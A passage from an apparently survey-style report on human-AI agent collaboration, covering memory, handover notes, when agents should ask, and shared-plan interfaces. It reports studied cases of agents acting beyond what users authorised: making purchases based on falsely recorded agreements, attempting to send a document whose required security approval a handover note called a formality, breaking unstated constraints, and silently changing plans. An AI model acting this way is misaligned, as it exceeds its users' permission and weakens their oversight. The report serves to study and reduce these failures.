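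Saving a memory can create a false agreement. In another scenario, the assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors, and the user changed the subject to a passport. The memory system recorded that the user "prefers author-narrated audiobooks", and all four models later bought one without asking. When two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, saved proposals that the user had ignored, they recorded 86% to 100% of them as confirmed information or facts about the user. In Clark and Schaefer's terms, they stored a presentation as though the user had accepted it.

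Recording the user's response to each proposal helps a great deal. With reasoning turned on, DeepSeek-Flash had a sensitivity of 0.07 when it received only a list of past proposals, and 0.73 when the list also showed which ones the user had accepted.

Chen and colleagues turned this into a ledger that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which words show this. The harness checks consequential actions against the ledger and the original conversation. With one memory system, the method cut unauthorised actions from 44% to 8% for Qwen3.8-Flash and from 30% to 9% for DeepSeek-Flash. Sensitivity rose only to 0.51 and 0.36 respectively, partly because an agent must also act without asking when it has permission.

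Real conversations are harder to record in this way. Of 395 proposals that assistants made in public chat logs, users explicitly accepted 7% and ignored 24%. In 41% of cases they simply carried on with the proposed activity, which may mean they agreed for now but not for every future occasion.

### Restatements that replace what was said

Common ground can shift even while the whole conversation is still in the model's context. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, April 2026) describes cases in which a model restates something from earlier in the conversation, gets it wrong and presents it as settled. The original words remain in the transcript, but the work continues from the incorrect restatement.

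In one case, a frustrated programmer wrote that "we will build back into the framework and unify it" one day, but today he needed a way out of a loop. The model agreed and offered a plan with "no 'later we'll unify'", which rejected work he had only postponed. In the other case, a user asked whether "we" were sneaking a different section into the methodology of a document the user and the model had written together. The model replied that "you've been sneaking" it in, leaving out its own part.

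Such errors are hard to correct because the user has to notice that the history is wrong and reopen a question the model treats as closed. A summary may then carry the error into the next session. Bensen showed the first case to models from ten families in 40 sessions, and none identified the reversal without help.

Both cases come from Bensen's own sessions, Bensen alone judged the models' answers, and only the first case went through the test. The cases show that these errors happen, but not how often. The evidence for the proposed causes is even weaker, since it comes partly from models' explanations of what went wrong.

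### When the person loses track

The manager's understanding fades too. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) uses "cognitive debt" for the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding of its own software. According to *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), agents write code faster than developers can understand it, so teams accept code that works before anyone can explain it. Some teams then ask the agents to diagnose the faults as well. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that there are few measurements of this loss of understanding.

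A person who returns after an hour can easily find the agent's window but may have forgotten what they meant to do there. *Omo* (2026) proposes giving each piece of work a fixed place in a virtual space to help the person remember, but nobody has tested whether this works. *Sidekick* (2026) describes a more direct remedy for agents that operate a computer. When the user returns, the agent stays paused while the system plays a summary of the agent's recent actions, with screenshots.

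People seem to like AI-written summaries when they resume a task. In *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026), participants who resumed a literature search rated such summaries as better support than their own notes. The ratings do not measure whether the summaries were correct. A summary of actions also will not reveal that the agent has lost a limit it was given, so the agent should also restate what it is treating as allowed and forbidden.

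The person also has to tell the agent what has changed. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) examines a research project that progressed while its AI partner was not involved. No memory system could have recovered those developments, because nobody had told the AI about them. If the auditors have given the billing manager a new deadline in the meantime, she has to mention it.

### Notes written from notes

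An agent that takes over from another often starts with only the files and a short note. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured what is lost in such notes, using 56 small games with hidden rules. Either a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history, or eight agents played one round each and left the next a note of up to 300 characters. All six models learned less with the handovers. For four of them, the eighth agent did only about as well as the single agent had after four rounds.

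Two further arrangements locate the loss:

$$M - R = (M - F) + (F - C) + (C - R).$$

$M$ is the single agent's average score and $R$ is the chain's. $F$ is the score when each new agent receives the full record, and $C$ is the score when it receives a 300-character note whose writer could read the full record. The loss from changing agents is $M - F$, the loss from summarising once is $F - C$, and the loss from summarising summaries is $C - R$. On the ten games where gpt-6.1-sol lost the most points, these were −0.05, 0.82 and 1.82 points on a five-point scale, so about 70% of the total loss came from summarising summaries. For the weaker gpt-5.6-terra, the share was 40%.

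Telling the writers to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open did not help, because they could not list a rule they had not yet worked out. Clues that made no sense after one round disappeared before a later agent could connect them. Liu therefore recommends that harnesses keep the full record and write every new summary from it. The games are artificial, but many harnesses also build each summary from the previous one.

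Notes still save the next agent work. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted coding agents and had other agents take over. Given only the files, one successor model needed a median of 99 actions and results to finish. The median fell to 55 with notes under fixed headings, 53 with free-form notes, and 41 with the full log. The share of tasks solved changed less.

An agent's choice of what to include in its notes matters more as the task gets longer. *The Agent Board* (2026) had an agent migrate database tables, write a note, resume from that note and then give four facts, including a setting it had discovered during the migration. The agent got all four right in 20 of 20 runs with 10 tables, 15 of 20 with 50 tables, and 1 of 20 with 200.

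A handover note can also mention a limit but make it sound optional. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewing agent found that a document needed security approval before anyone sent it. The handover note called the approval a formality, and the next agent tried to send the document.

Sun and colleagues repaired a set of damaged notes by adding four facts: that the action must wait, what has to happen first, who can decide, and what to do meanwhile. Forbidden actions fell from 85% to zero. In a separate comparison, an explicit stop alone brought them to zero, while naming only the missing condition left them at 73%. The setup exaggerates this contrast because the receiving agents were told not to let mere caveats stop them.

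### Standing instructions and decision logs

Users can keep lasting instructions outside the conversation, in a file such as AGENTS.md that the harness loads into each session. According to *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), these files typically describe the project, its tools and its style rules. Summarising the conversation does not change the file, so the harness can always reload it.

However, agents do not reliably follow such files. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 instructions against changes agents had made in public software projects. Average compliance was 59.8%, and most instructions were either always or never followed. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that compliance tended to fall as an agent wrote more code in a session, and suggests that the harness repeat important rules along the way.

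Rules have even less effect when they are in a file that the harness does not load. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), agents opened a project's policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. They never followed the rules that required them to refuse a task or hand it to a person, although there were few tests of those rules.

Context files also do little to improve an agent's skill. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found that they had no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs, because the agents failed at the programming itself rather than for lack of project information. Outdated files can also mislead agents. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment in which two coding agents followed outdated instructions in about 90% of choices. It also cites a system that raised compliance from 67% to 88% by turning written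 rules into automatic checks outside the model.

A decision log records what the parties have settled and what is still open. *Work Agents* (2026) suggests including agreed requirements, source versions, pending approvals and completed actions. Chen and colleagues' ledger is a tested example, but its benefit over checking the original conversation was clear for only one of two models.

### A handover note

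Hospitals have long used fixed formats for handing over patients. I-PASS, for example, covers the severity of the illness, a summary of the patient, a list of actions, and what to do if things change, and ends with the receiver restating the case. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) reports that medical errors fell after hospitals adopted such formats. Air traffic controllers use checklists of bare facts, such as the runway in use, and rely on the next controller to know what those facts imply. A new agent may lack that background, so its briefing needs to state the implications too.

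Bishop and colleagues combined workers' own reports with system logs and marked the source of each fact. In 13 test cases, the combined reports preserved more useful information than either source alone, and they contained less misinformation than a model's direct summary of both. Nobody had to resume the work from these reports, so their effect on a successor is unknown.

Suppose the billing manager goes on leave and her deputy takes over, with a new agent. An automatic summary might read: "Copy converted. Bills compared, totals match. Next: switch the live database." The old agent did compare the totals, but nobody in billing has looked at the bills. The deputy and the new agent could both conclude that the manager's condition has been met. A better note would read:

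- Purpose: Every customer must receive a correct bill from the new database.
- Stop: Do not switch the live database.
- Until: A person in billing has compared old and new bills. So far the agent has compared only the totals.
- Who decides: The deputy, while the manager is away.
- Meanwhile: Correct errors in the copy.
- Agreed: Tax-exempt accounts stay separate (manager's instruction).
- Proposed, not agreed: Delete the old database a week after the switch (agent's suggestion, no reply).
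- Unexplained: Fourteen bills differ by less than a pound. The full log is in the project folder.

The "Until" line prevents the misunderstanding by specifying which comparison counts. The line about deleting the old database keeps the agent's suggestion from being mistaken for the manager's decision. The difference in the fourteen bills may be trivial, but the old agent has not found the cause, and the new agent cannot investigate the difference unless it knows about it.

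Before the new agent starts, the deputy should ask it what it will do next and what must happen before the switch. If it wrongly says that the bills have already been checked, she can correct it while the old database is still running.

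## Deciding when the agent should stop and ask

While correcting the copy, the deputy's new agent finds two accounts with the same company name but different addresses. They could be two branches of one customer or two unrelated firms. The agent can guess or ask the deputy. Asking about every such pair would save her little or no work, but if the agent never asks, it will eventually merge accounts that should stay apart.

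Researchers use the term "mixed-initiative interaction" for work in which either the person or the machine can take the lead. In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research treated the machine's side of it as a decision problem in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. His program LookOut read each email that a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Horvitz calculated the expected value of acting as

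$$eu(A) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G).$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the user has the goal $G$, $u(A,G)$ is the value of acting if they do, and $u(A,\neg G)$ is the value of acting if they don't. The formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form, and the program chooses the option with the highest expected value. Usually, the program does nothing when $p$ is low, asks when $p$ is in the middle, and acts when $p$ is high.

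### A rule for asking

An agent with a task to finish usually has to choose between guessing and asking. Let $p$ be the chance that it has understood correctly, $L$ the cost of a wrong guess and $c$ the cost of asking, and suppose that an answer settles the matter. A guess costs nothing if it is right and $L$ if it is wrong, so its average cost is $(1-p)L$. A question costs $c$ either way. The agent should therefore ask when

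$$(1-p)L > c, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

If a wrong merge would take the deputy 60 minutes to repair and a question takes three minutes of her time, the agent should ask whenever $p$ is below 95%. At 90%, a guess would use six minutes of her time on average, twice as much as a question. At 98%, it would use just over one minute, so the agent should carry on. If the repair took only ten minutes, the threshold would drop to 70%.

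An instruction such as "ask if you are less than 90% sure" doesn't account for these differences in stakes. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaces such fixed thresholds with a more general calculation. The agent estimates how much an answer would improve its decision on average, and asks only if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking. Across games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

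A wrong guess also does less harm when the person can easily correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that accounts for possible corrections when calculating whether to ask a question. When simulated users could easily correct an answer, the agent often calculated that a question would add nothing. In household tasks where it could not count on corrections, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences with about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask, which satisfied 44%.

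### What the rule leaves out

The rule needs an accurate $p$, and agents tend to overrate their own work. Suppose the deputy's agent reports 97% confidence on pairs where it is right only 80% of the time. It will guess to save her three minutes, but each guess will lose 12 minutes on average. Better calibration would not fully solve this, because an agent can only weigh the interpretations it has thought of. The first agent didn't think of a second way to read two rows with the same name and address, so it had no doubt to measure.

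For irreversible actions, the confidence an agent needs to act without asking is too high to verify in practice. If a mistake would take two working days to repair, the agent should ask unless it is at least 99.7% sure. Checking whether an agent that reports 99.9% confidence is right that often, rather than 99.5% of the time, would take records of more than a thousand similar decisions. A fixed prohibition is safer for such actions, and the handover note contains one for the live database.

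The rule also assumes that somebody is there to answer. Research on adjustable autonomy, in which an agent can hand decisions to a person or take them back, has dealt with this problem. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes a system that gave each member of a research group a software assistant called Friday, which rescheduled meetings and volunteered its user for presentations. In an early version, Friday waited indefinitely whenever it had passed a decision to its user, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The developers then had it act alone after five minutes without a reply. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly meeting when the time ran out, and another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

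Scerri and colleagues concluded that the agent should plan a whole sequence of transfers in advance. They write "ask the human, wait five minutes, then decide alone" as $H(5)A$. If the quality of each party's decisions stays constant, the expected value of waiting up to $T$ minutes is

$$EU = \int_0^T P(t)\,[Q_H - W(t)]\,dt + \left(1 - \int_0^T P(t)\,dt\right)[Q_A - W(T)].$$

$Q_H$ and $Q_A$ are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, $P(t)$ describes how likely the human is to reply at time $t$, and $W(t)$ is the harm from waiting until then. The first term covers the case where the human replies in time, and the second covers the case where no reply comes. A sequence can also include a step that allows more time for a reply, such as one long postponement instead of 50 short ones. The deputy's agent could do this by working on other accounts. If she still hasn't replied,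 it could leave the two accounts separate and list them for her.

Finally, the more questions a person gets, the more time each additional one takes. If the first question the deputy gets in the morning takes three minutes and each further one takes three minutes more than the last, ten questions take 165 minutes, instead of the 30 they would take at three minutes each. With several agents, one agent's question can also delay the answer to another's. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that stop at the same time with questions for the same person. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

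In their model, each agent can ask, get on with other parts of its task, or search existing records for the answer. Searching becomes less promising with each failure. If the answer is in the records with probability $r$, and one search finds it with probability $\alpha$ when it is there, then after $k$ failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

$$q(k) = \frac{r\alpha(1-\alpha)^k}{1-r+r(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

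With $r$ and $\alpha$ both at one half, this falls from 25% for the first search to under 6% after three failures. Wang and colleagues also show that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking earlier, because the person can reply while the agent works. No method that ranks each agent's question separately is always optimal, because the best order depends on all the questions waiting. A policy that estimated how much each pair of tasks would delay each other had an 18–31% lower cost, on average, than three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly and that each task lacks only one piece of information.

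Agents ask fewer questions when they are told the user is busy. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 tasks with missing details and varied the description of the user. The model asked 266 questions in 300 runs when told the user was waiting to help, and 124 when told the user was very busy. Access to the user raised its score by 25.6 points in the first case and 16.7 in the second. A user can therefore adjust $c$ with a sentence in the instructions, but if the agent asks fewer questions, it also benefits less from the user's help.

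### Whether agents notice that something is missing

The agent can only make these calculations once it notices that information is missing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and withheld three to five necessary pieces of information from each. In one task, the agent must count "quick pit stops" without being told what "quick" means. The agent has a tool that answers questions about the withheld information. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

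| Model | Database tasks, everything provided | Database tasks, agent must ask | Programming tasks, everything provided | Programming tasks, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91 | 39 | 69 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 35 | 85 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86 | 17 | 67 | 1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86 | 5 | 67 | 2 |

An agent must fill every gap to pass, which makes the test severe. Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, and at that rate it would find all of four independent gaps only about 14% of the time. Most gaps were also found only during the work. When Opus 4.6 had the task description but could not inspect the database, it found 11% of them. An agent that asked all its questions before starting would therefore miss many gaps. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask well-aimed questions, which raised its success rate, and the improvement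 carried over between the two kinds of task.

Newer models still have difficulty, especially when a request leaves out a constraint. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses on tasks that lacked a goal, some context or a constraint. When the goal wasn't clearly stated, agents completed 14% of runs. When the request left out a constraint, such as a ban on opening certain files, they completed 77.5%, about the same as with full instructions, and broke the unstated constraint in every run they completed. Because the agents hadn't been told about the constraint, it would be unfair to call this disobedience, though it harms the user just as much.

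Agents received no replies in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of replies by substituting results from runs with full instructions. Replies would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing. An agent tends to stop when it lacks a goal, but a missing constraint, like the wholesaler's tax rule, gives it no reason to. The harness also affected how often agents asked questions, which they did in 26.6% of incomplete tasks in one harness and in 8.5–10.7% in the other three.

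Asking more often doesn't help if the questions are poor. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions asked across all models, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated.

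Some agents recognise that they are missing information but carry on. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with a meaningless placeholder. In some responses, the model acknowledged that it had no task but still acted, although it could have asked. More reasoning may not help, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

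### Who stops the work in practice

The best evidence on real use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%.

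Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The harness required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the change may also reflect people adjusting their settings.

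On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This shows that Claude adjusts to difficulty but, as Anthropic acknowledges, not that it asks at the right moments. The reasons for its stops suggest that it often doesn't. The most common was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. People supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of their interruptions, some of which Claude could have obtained earlier by asking. Claude itself classified these reasons, and nearly all the sessions involved software.

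### How questions affect the person's checking

A good question from an agent can make the person less careful afterwards. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people judged an AI assistant's recommendations on everyday decisions such as renting a flat. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and tailored its answer to the replies. Everyone saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the brief.

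| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions also felt better understood. They were most likely to miss an error when it was close to the subject of a question, accepting 60% of these faulty recommendations, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves. The faulty recommendation matched their preference but was for a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

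The experiment cannot separate the effects of being asked and of getting a more personal answer, and the participants didn't have to live with the flat or the lock. The difference in how often the two groups reported the errors could also be due to chance. Still, the result fits the theory of grounding. A question and a reply are evidence of understanding, and people may assume that this understanding covers matters they never discussed. If the agent asks the deputy about school accounts, she may check those accounts less carefully afterwards. So when the agent reports back, it should show how it handled her other requirements for those accounts as well as the point she settled.

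### Who has the authority to decide

The asking rule weighs the downsides of asking against those of not asking, but some decisions belong to the person no matter how confident the agent is. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, a report from the autonomous agents and multi-agent systems (AAMAS) research community, that users usually state the result they want much more explicitly than who may decide what along the way. In their example, a personal assistant organising a busy week may be free to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting, even if it correctly predicts that the user would agree.

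Besides acting or asking, an agent can wait, interrupt, refuse or transfer control, according to Mirsky and colleagues. They recommend adapting older models of adjustable autonomy to choose between these options, taking into account uncertain tool results, whether an action can be reversed, what the agent is permitted to do and whether anyone is available. Their report offers these ideas as research proposals and does not test them.

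Mirsky and colleagues also want the software around the model to record who is responsible for what and which commitments are outstanding, so that a failure leads to coordination and not just another call to the model. Suppose the deputy's agent has agreed to have the copy ready before the monthly billing run but is still waiting for her answer to a question. It has no authority to answer for her, but it should warn her, while she can still change the date, that the copy will be late.

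## Interfaces for planning and working together

The deputy would depend less on warnings from the agent if the agent's plan for the migration stayed on her screen, with the progress of each step and the date of the billing run. She could see that the copy was going to be late, and move a step or change the date. Several research groups have built interfaces around such a shared plan. Other interfaces let a person and an agent work in the same document, or show one person what several agents are doing.

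### What a shared plan can do

Suppose the agent's plan includes "4. Merge duplicate customers" and "5. Compare old and new bills for 20 customers", and a marker shows that it has reached step 4. The deputy can see the agent's progress and what it intends to do next. If the agent takes its instructions from the list, she can redirect it by changing 20 to 200 in step 5. The list also helps with common ground, because "step 5" means the same thing to both of them.

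Users can spot problems in an agent's plan that a clarifying question would not bring up. In an example from *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. The request is clear, so the agent has nothing to ask and plans to look on Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger can correct the plan before the agent starts.

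All this depends on the agent following the list. If the agent ignores an edit, the list gives the user no control and misleads them about what the agent will do.

### Editable plans

Magentic-UI is a Microsoft research prototype for tasks on the web. One half of the screen shows the conversation and the plan, and the other half shows the browser that the agent controls. The user can edit the plan directly or by message, and the agent starts only after the user accepts it. While the agent works, the user can pause it, use the browser themselves and then hand back control. The system also prompts the user for approval before risky actions. Its developers labelled each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible, and a language model decides which of the "possibly" cases need the user's approval.

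Mozannar and colleagues tested the system with simulated users on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires searching the web and working with files. GPT-4o agents working alone answered 30.3% correctly. With help from a simulated user running on a stronger model, they answered 42.6%. With a simulated user that ran on GPT-4o but had a human-written plan for each question, they answered 51.9%, although the agents asked for help in only 10% of tasks. In 18% of tasks, that simulated user supplied the final answer because the agents had not produced one. The gain came from a partner who knew more, and the test provides little evidence about the on-screen interface because the simulated users did not need it.

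Twelve people also tried Magentic-UI, with no other interface for comparison. Many edited the plan before the work began, usually to add their own preferences. Ten tried to change it during the work, with mixed success, and three complained that the system had not incorporated their changes. Five of the 12 said they would like to use Magentic-UI frequently. The study shows that people use these controls when they have them, but not whether the controls improve the result.

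In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) compared a Microsoft Excel agent with and without their planning mode, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Twenty-four spreadsheet users tried both versions. In planning mode, the agent reads the workbook, asks clarifying questions and then writes a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps. Users can edit, reorder or delete steps, and can choose to run the plan only up to a step they choose.

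They preferred the planning mode and made fewer refinements afterwards, but their final workbooks did not differ notably. Kumar and colleagues attribute the better experience mainly to features such as the clarifying questions, which drew out requirements that people otherwise added one at a time. Planning thus helped people and the agent reach a shared understanding earlier.

### Dividing the steps between person and agent

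In *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), the plan is a bulleted list inside a researcher's project document. Each step is assigned to either the agent or the researcher, and the researcher can reassign it with a click. The agent can run one step at a time, or continue until it reaches a step assigned to the researcher. The researcher can also correct a step's result before the next step uses it, for example by removing irrelevant papers from a list. Like an interdependence analysis table, the plan shows who performs each step, but unlike the table, it has no place to record how the other party could help.

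Sixteen researchers used Cocoa for one task from their own projects and a chat window for another, with the same GPT-4o agent behind both. They gave Cocoa a median rating of 4 out of 5 for how easily they could steer it, and the chat a 3. Ratings for ease of use and usefulness of the results did not differ significantly. With Cocoa, participants spent less of the session passively inspecting output (34%, compared with 54% with the chat) and more time correcting results.

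The gain was in steering the agent. But the chat used for comparison had no plan, so the comparison cannot show whether the gain came from the plan, the editable results or the division of steps. The division probably contributed least, because most participants gave every step to the agent. Some were curious about what it could do, and others felt they had no time to do steps themselves.

Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week in their own research and kept more of the work for themselves. They handled steps such as making strategic decisions, reading closely and developing an argument, and left the agent to search for papers and suggest ideas. There was no comparison condition, so the study doesn't show whether this was a good way to divide the work.

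Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined this division in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Claude took about eight actions after each message when people kept most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

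Claude did more work per message for people who knew the subject well, taking about 12 actions for experts and five for novices. Novices reached verified success, which required evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, so an accountant who has never used Python but can state exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. In sessions that produced code, people outside software occupations reached verified success almost as often (29%) as people in them (34%).

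This is encouraging for the billing manager, but one model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and it treated precise instructions and corrections as signs of expertise. A session that was going badly for other reasons could therefore make its user look less expert.

The count also treats all decisions alike. At the wholesaler, the choice of how to recognise duplicate rows determines whether schools pay tax they do not owe, yet it looks like an execution decision, which people usually leave to the agent. The Excel planning mode could hide such a choice because it leaves low-level details out of its plans to keep them readable.

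### How plans fail

When an agent changes course because of something unexpected, the plan on the screen no longer describes what it is doing. *Plover* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an analyst whose agent is copying figures into a long online form. A dialog box appears, and the agent adapts without showing what it changed. It later types a value into the wrong field. When the analyst tries to correct this with a message, the agent rewrites the whole workflow, including parts that were fine.

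The Plover system shows every change of plan as a revision that the user can inspect. A revision affects only steps the agent has not yet carried out. The user can edit a step, type guidance or mark the right field on a screenshot. All six people who tried an early version found marking a screenshot more precise than describing a location in words.

In Plover's main test, a demonstration, the agent attempted 38 difficult tasks alone and fell short on 26. When it repeated those 26 with an expert intervening an average of twice per task, 23 went better and 17 succeeded completely. This shows that someone who knows the system well can repair many failures, but not that ordinary users could, or that an editable plan works better than a chat message. Some of the tasks might also have gone better on a second attempt without help.

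*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes that before reporting, the agent must review any material departures from what it was asked to do, then correct the work, ask the user or qualify its conclusion. Because the agent performs this review itself, it may overlook a departure it never recognised as one.

People also approve plans they cannot judge. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single actions, but they can reject a bad plan only if they see what is wrong with it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of agents as everyday assistants, warns that plausible plans can mislead users into trusting both the plan and its execution, and that its participants may have overlooked convincing but wrong steps. A user who didn't know about the tax-exempt accounts would see nothing wrong with the step "merge rows with the same name and address".

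People face the same difficulty when they check finished work, because their checks may not be able to reveal a silent defect. Dissanayake and colleagues argue that users need help recognising when the evidence in front of them cannot support their conclusion. A plan could provide some of that help by listing, beside each step, what would show that the step had gone wrong. For the merge, that might be any customer whose tax changes between the old bill and the new one.

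Finally, some steps become clear only once the work is under way. Nobody can plan how to correct the fourteen bills that differ by less than a pound before finding out why they differ. In both Cocoa studies, researchers changed their plans after seeing early results, and some who were brainstorming could not specify the next step until the previous one had finished. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend short, partial plans for open-ended work and complete plans for predictable work such as a literature review.

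Replanning can also discard too much. When an edit made the rest of a plan incoherent, Cocoa replaced the later steps with new ones, but some participants wanted to keep the old steps because their results might still be useful. Several Magentic-UI users similarly asked for a way to change a completed step and rerun the work from there.

### Working in one space without turns

A person and an agent can also coordinate by editing shared work. In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), both can edit the same travel plan, data notebook or draft without waiting for the other to finish a turn. For example, a user can correct a paragraph while the agent is still searching for papers. The software notifies them when the shared work changes, when a message arrives, or when nobody has done anything for a while.

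Ninety-nine people worked this way with a GPT-4o agent in 150 sessions. Users preferred the joint result to the agent's solo result for 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of literature reviews. The agent working alone had only the opening request, while the joint result also drew on everything the user said or changed later, so the gain came from the user's knowledge and steering. Between 21% and 32% of users' actions were direct changes to the shared work, and most of the rest were messages.

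Shao and colleagues tested whether the absence of turns mattered by having professionals use the same agent with and without enforced turns, with 20 participants for each of two tasks. For both tasks, 70% preferred to work without enforced turns. In travel planning, average satisfaction rose from 3.55 with enforced turns to 3.95 without them, out of 5, while the rating of the plan rose only from 0.81 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1.

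Freedom to act at any time also creates more ways to fail. Communication failures, such as not reporting that a job was finished, occurred in 65% of the sessions with real people, and in 40% the agent lost track of the state of the work or the conversation. In simulations with a limit of 30 steps, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet delivered 99% of travel plans when it worked alone and 68% when it worked with a simulated user, though the plans it delivered with the user were better. When the agent first had to decide whether to act, send a message or wait, it delivered 94%, and the quality of the plans rose further. Every session with real people produced a result, because the people made sure of it.

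Those agents ran on models from 2024. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) used the same simulated tasks to test a new training method, which raised the share of completed tasks by 5.5 percentage points for one small model and 2.2 for a somewhat larger one. Neither figure measures how well the best current models collaborate. *Kolab* (2026) is closer to real work. It records professionals working with agents on their own problems, including what they do outside the chat, and collects people's ratings of individual steps.

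### Supervising several agents

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 developers who regularly ran several agents at once, most often three. The developers forgot what they had asked each agent to do, and sometimes didn't notice that an agent was waiting for an answer.

ParallelPilot adds a planning screen and a dashboard to the developers' usual tools. Before the work starts, a model identifies tasks that would change the same file or depend on one another, and proposes an order. The dashboard shows each task as a card under "Done", "Running Now" or "Next". When an agent needs its user, its card turns yellow, blinks and displays the question, and a button opens that agent's own window. Any such dashboard needs a signal that an agent is waiting, and providing it is one purpose of the pause messages in agent protocols.

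In August 2026, 16 developers worked on two sets of six small programming tasks, one with ParallelPilot and one without, for up to 20 minutes each. The last three rows of the table are average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
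| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| "I felt in control" | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| "My interventions redirected the agent" | 3.9 | 4.1 |

The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. Developers gained from better planning and from seeing which agent needed them, but they did not feel better able to steer the agents. The experiment tested all the features together, so it cannot separate the effects of the planning screen from those of the dashboard. It also did not require developers to review the code, so the higher output may include mistakes that a review would have caught and that someone would have to fix later.

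The interviews suggest two reasons why control did not improve. A dashboard can show that an agent is stuck, but not whether a busy agent is doing the right thing. Also, before they had the dashboard, some developers kept up their understanding by working out where each agent was in its work whenever they switched windows. With the dashboard they no longer had to, and one described this as "giving up my internal representation". When an agent then needed correcting, they first had to reconstruct the details. Long and colleagues recommend a short path from each status card to the code and evidence behind it.

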